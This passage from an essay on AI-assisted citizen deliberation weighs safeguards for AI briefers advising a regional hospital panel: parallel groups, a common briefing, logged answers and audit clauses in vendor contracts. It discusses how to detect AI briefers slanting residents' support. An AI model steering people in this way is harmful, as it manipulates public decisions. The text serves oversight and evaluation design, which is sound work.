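Adding panels would help more than enlarging them. The region could divide the same 200 residents into 20 groups of ten that never meet each other, with ten groups for each briefer. If separate groups varied by the same 10 points, the interval would be about 9 to 41 points. But the residents would lose the chance to deliberate as one body. As a compromise, the region could keep the groups apart until a first private vote, use that vote to measure the briefers' effect, and then bring everyone together.

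A gap in support doesn't show which briefer was slanted, and two briefers with the same slant would produce no gap. Adding a third set of groups that receive only the common briefing would help show how much each briefer changed support. If 50% of people in these groups approved the plan, the first briefer probably raised support by about 20 points and the second lowered it by about 5. Either change could result from good information, so someone would have to read the logs to see what the briefers told people.

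A panel of ordinary size is also too small for parallel groups to reveal anything but large steering effects. To detect a 7-point difference reliably, the region would need about 800 people for each briefer, even if participants didn't influence each other.

### What the safeguards cost

Each safeguard takes time or money, and some create new problems:

| Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|
| A rival plan | A second developer's fee, and twice as much for residents to learn |
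| A common briefing | Weeks of expert time, and any blind spot of the editors reaches everybody |
| An advocate and a critic | Much of the panel's meeting time |
| Logged answers | Reviewers' time, and less frank questions from residents |
| Parallel panels | Pay, rooms and facilitators for the extra residents |

The debates may be the hardest part to fit in. Sessions in Rahman and colleagues' experiment took about 11 minutes per claim. At that rate, debating 30 disputed claims about the hospital plan would take five and a half hours, which is most of a day for a panel that may meet for only four days. Organisers would have to choose the claims that matter most, and that choice can steer the panel too. The region could let residents pick some of the claims.

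Logging the AI's answers takes less work, because reviewers can check a random sample. If 100 residents each ask 20 questions, reading all 2,000 answers at two minutes each would take 67 hours, while reading a sample of 200 would take less than seven. If 1% of answers contain a particular error, the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one. Removing names from the log would make it easier for residents to ask embarrassing questions.

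Parallel panels are expensive if each needs 100 new members. Splitting one panel into separate small groups costs much less.

The region also needs staff who can run all this. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that most public institutions lack such staff, as well as suitable procurement rules, legal frameworks and the capacity to audit AI tools. Weinberg describes a common pattern in which an institution with few technical staff writes a loose specification, the vendor interprets it generously, and the institution waives or barely uses its right to audit the software. Election technology has international monitoring norms, but AI tools used in deliberation have no established certification standard.

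A weak contract could undo most of the hospital panel's design. The region would need the right to keep complete logs, test the exact version residents use, and stop the vendor from changing the model partway through. Weinberg recommends making a serious audit a condition of renewing the contract, which is a good rule for a long-running service. A one-off panel has no renewal, so it should make payment depend on the audit instead.

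Weinberg also wants public money for open-source platforms, technical staff within public bodies and minimum standards for transparency and the protection of minority views. With shared standards, regions would not each have to invent their own tests. He calls the necessary investment modest compared with spending on AI development, but gives no figures for what a region would pay.

However, he is too confident that the tools already exist and that the remaining obstacles are political and bureaucratic. He may be right about translation or sorting comments. For briefers, the best recent experiments with human judges concern short factual claims and show moderate gains. No published trial appears to have given a real panel competing AI briefers on a long-term plan, so even a region with excellent staff would still have to find out whether the design works.

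A region with little money and no technical staff could start with the common briefing and a well-paid human critic, since neither requires it to audit a model.
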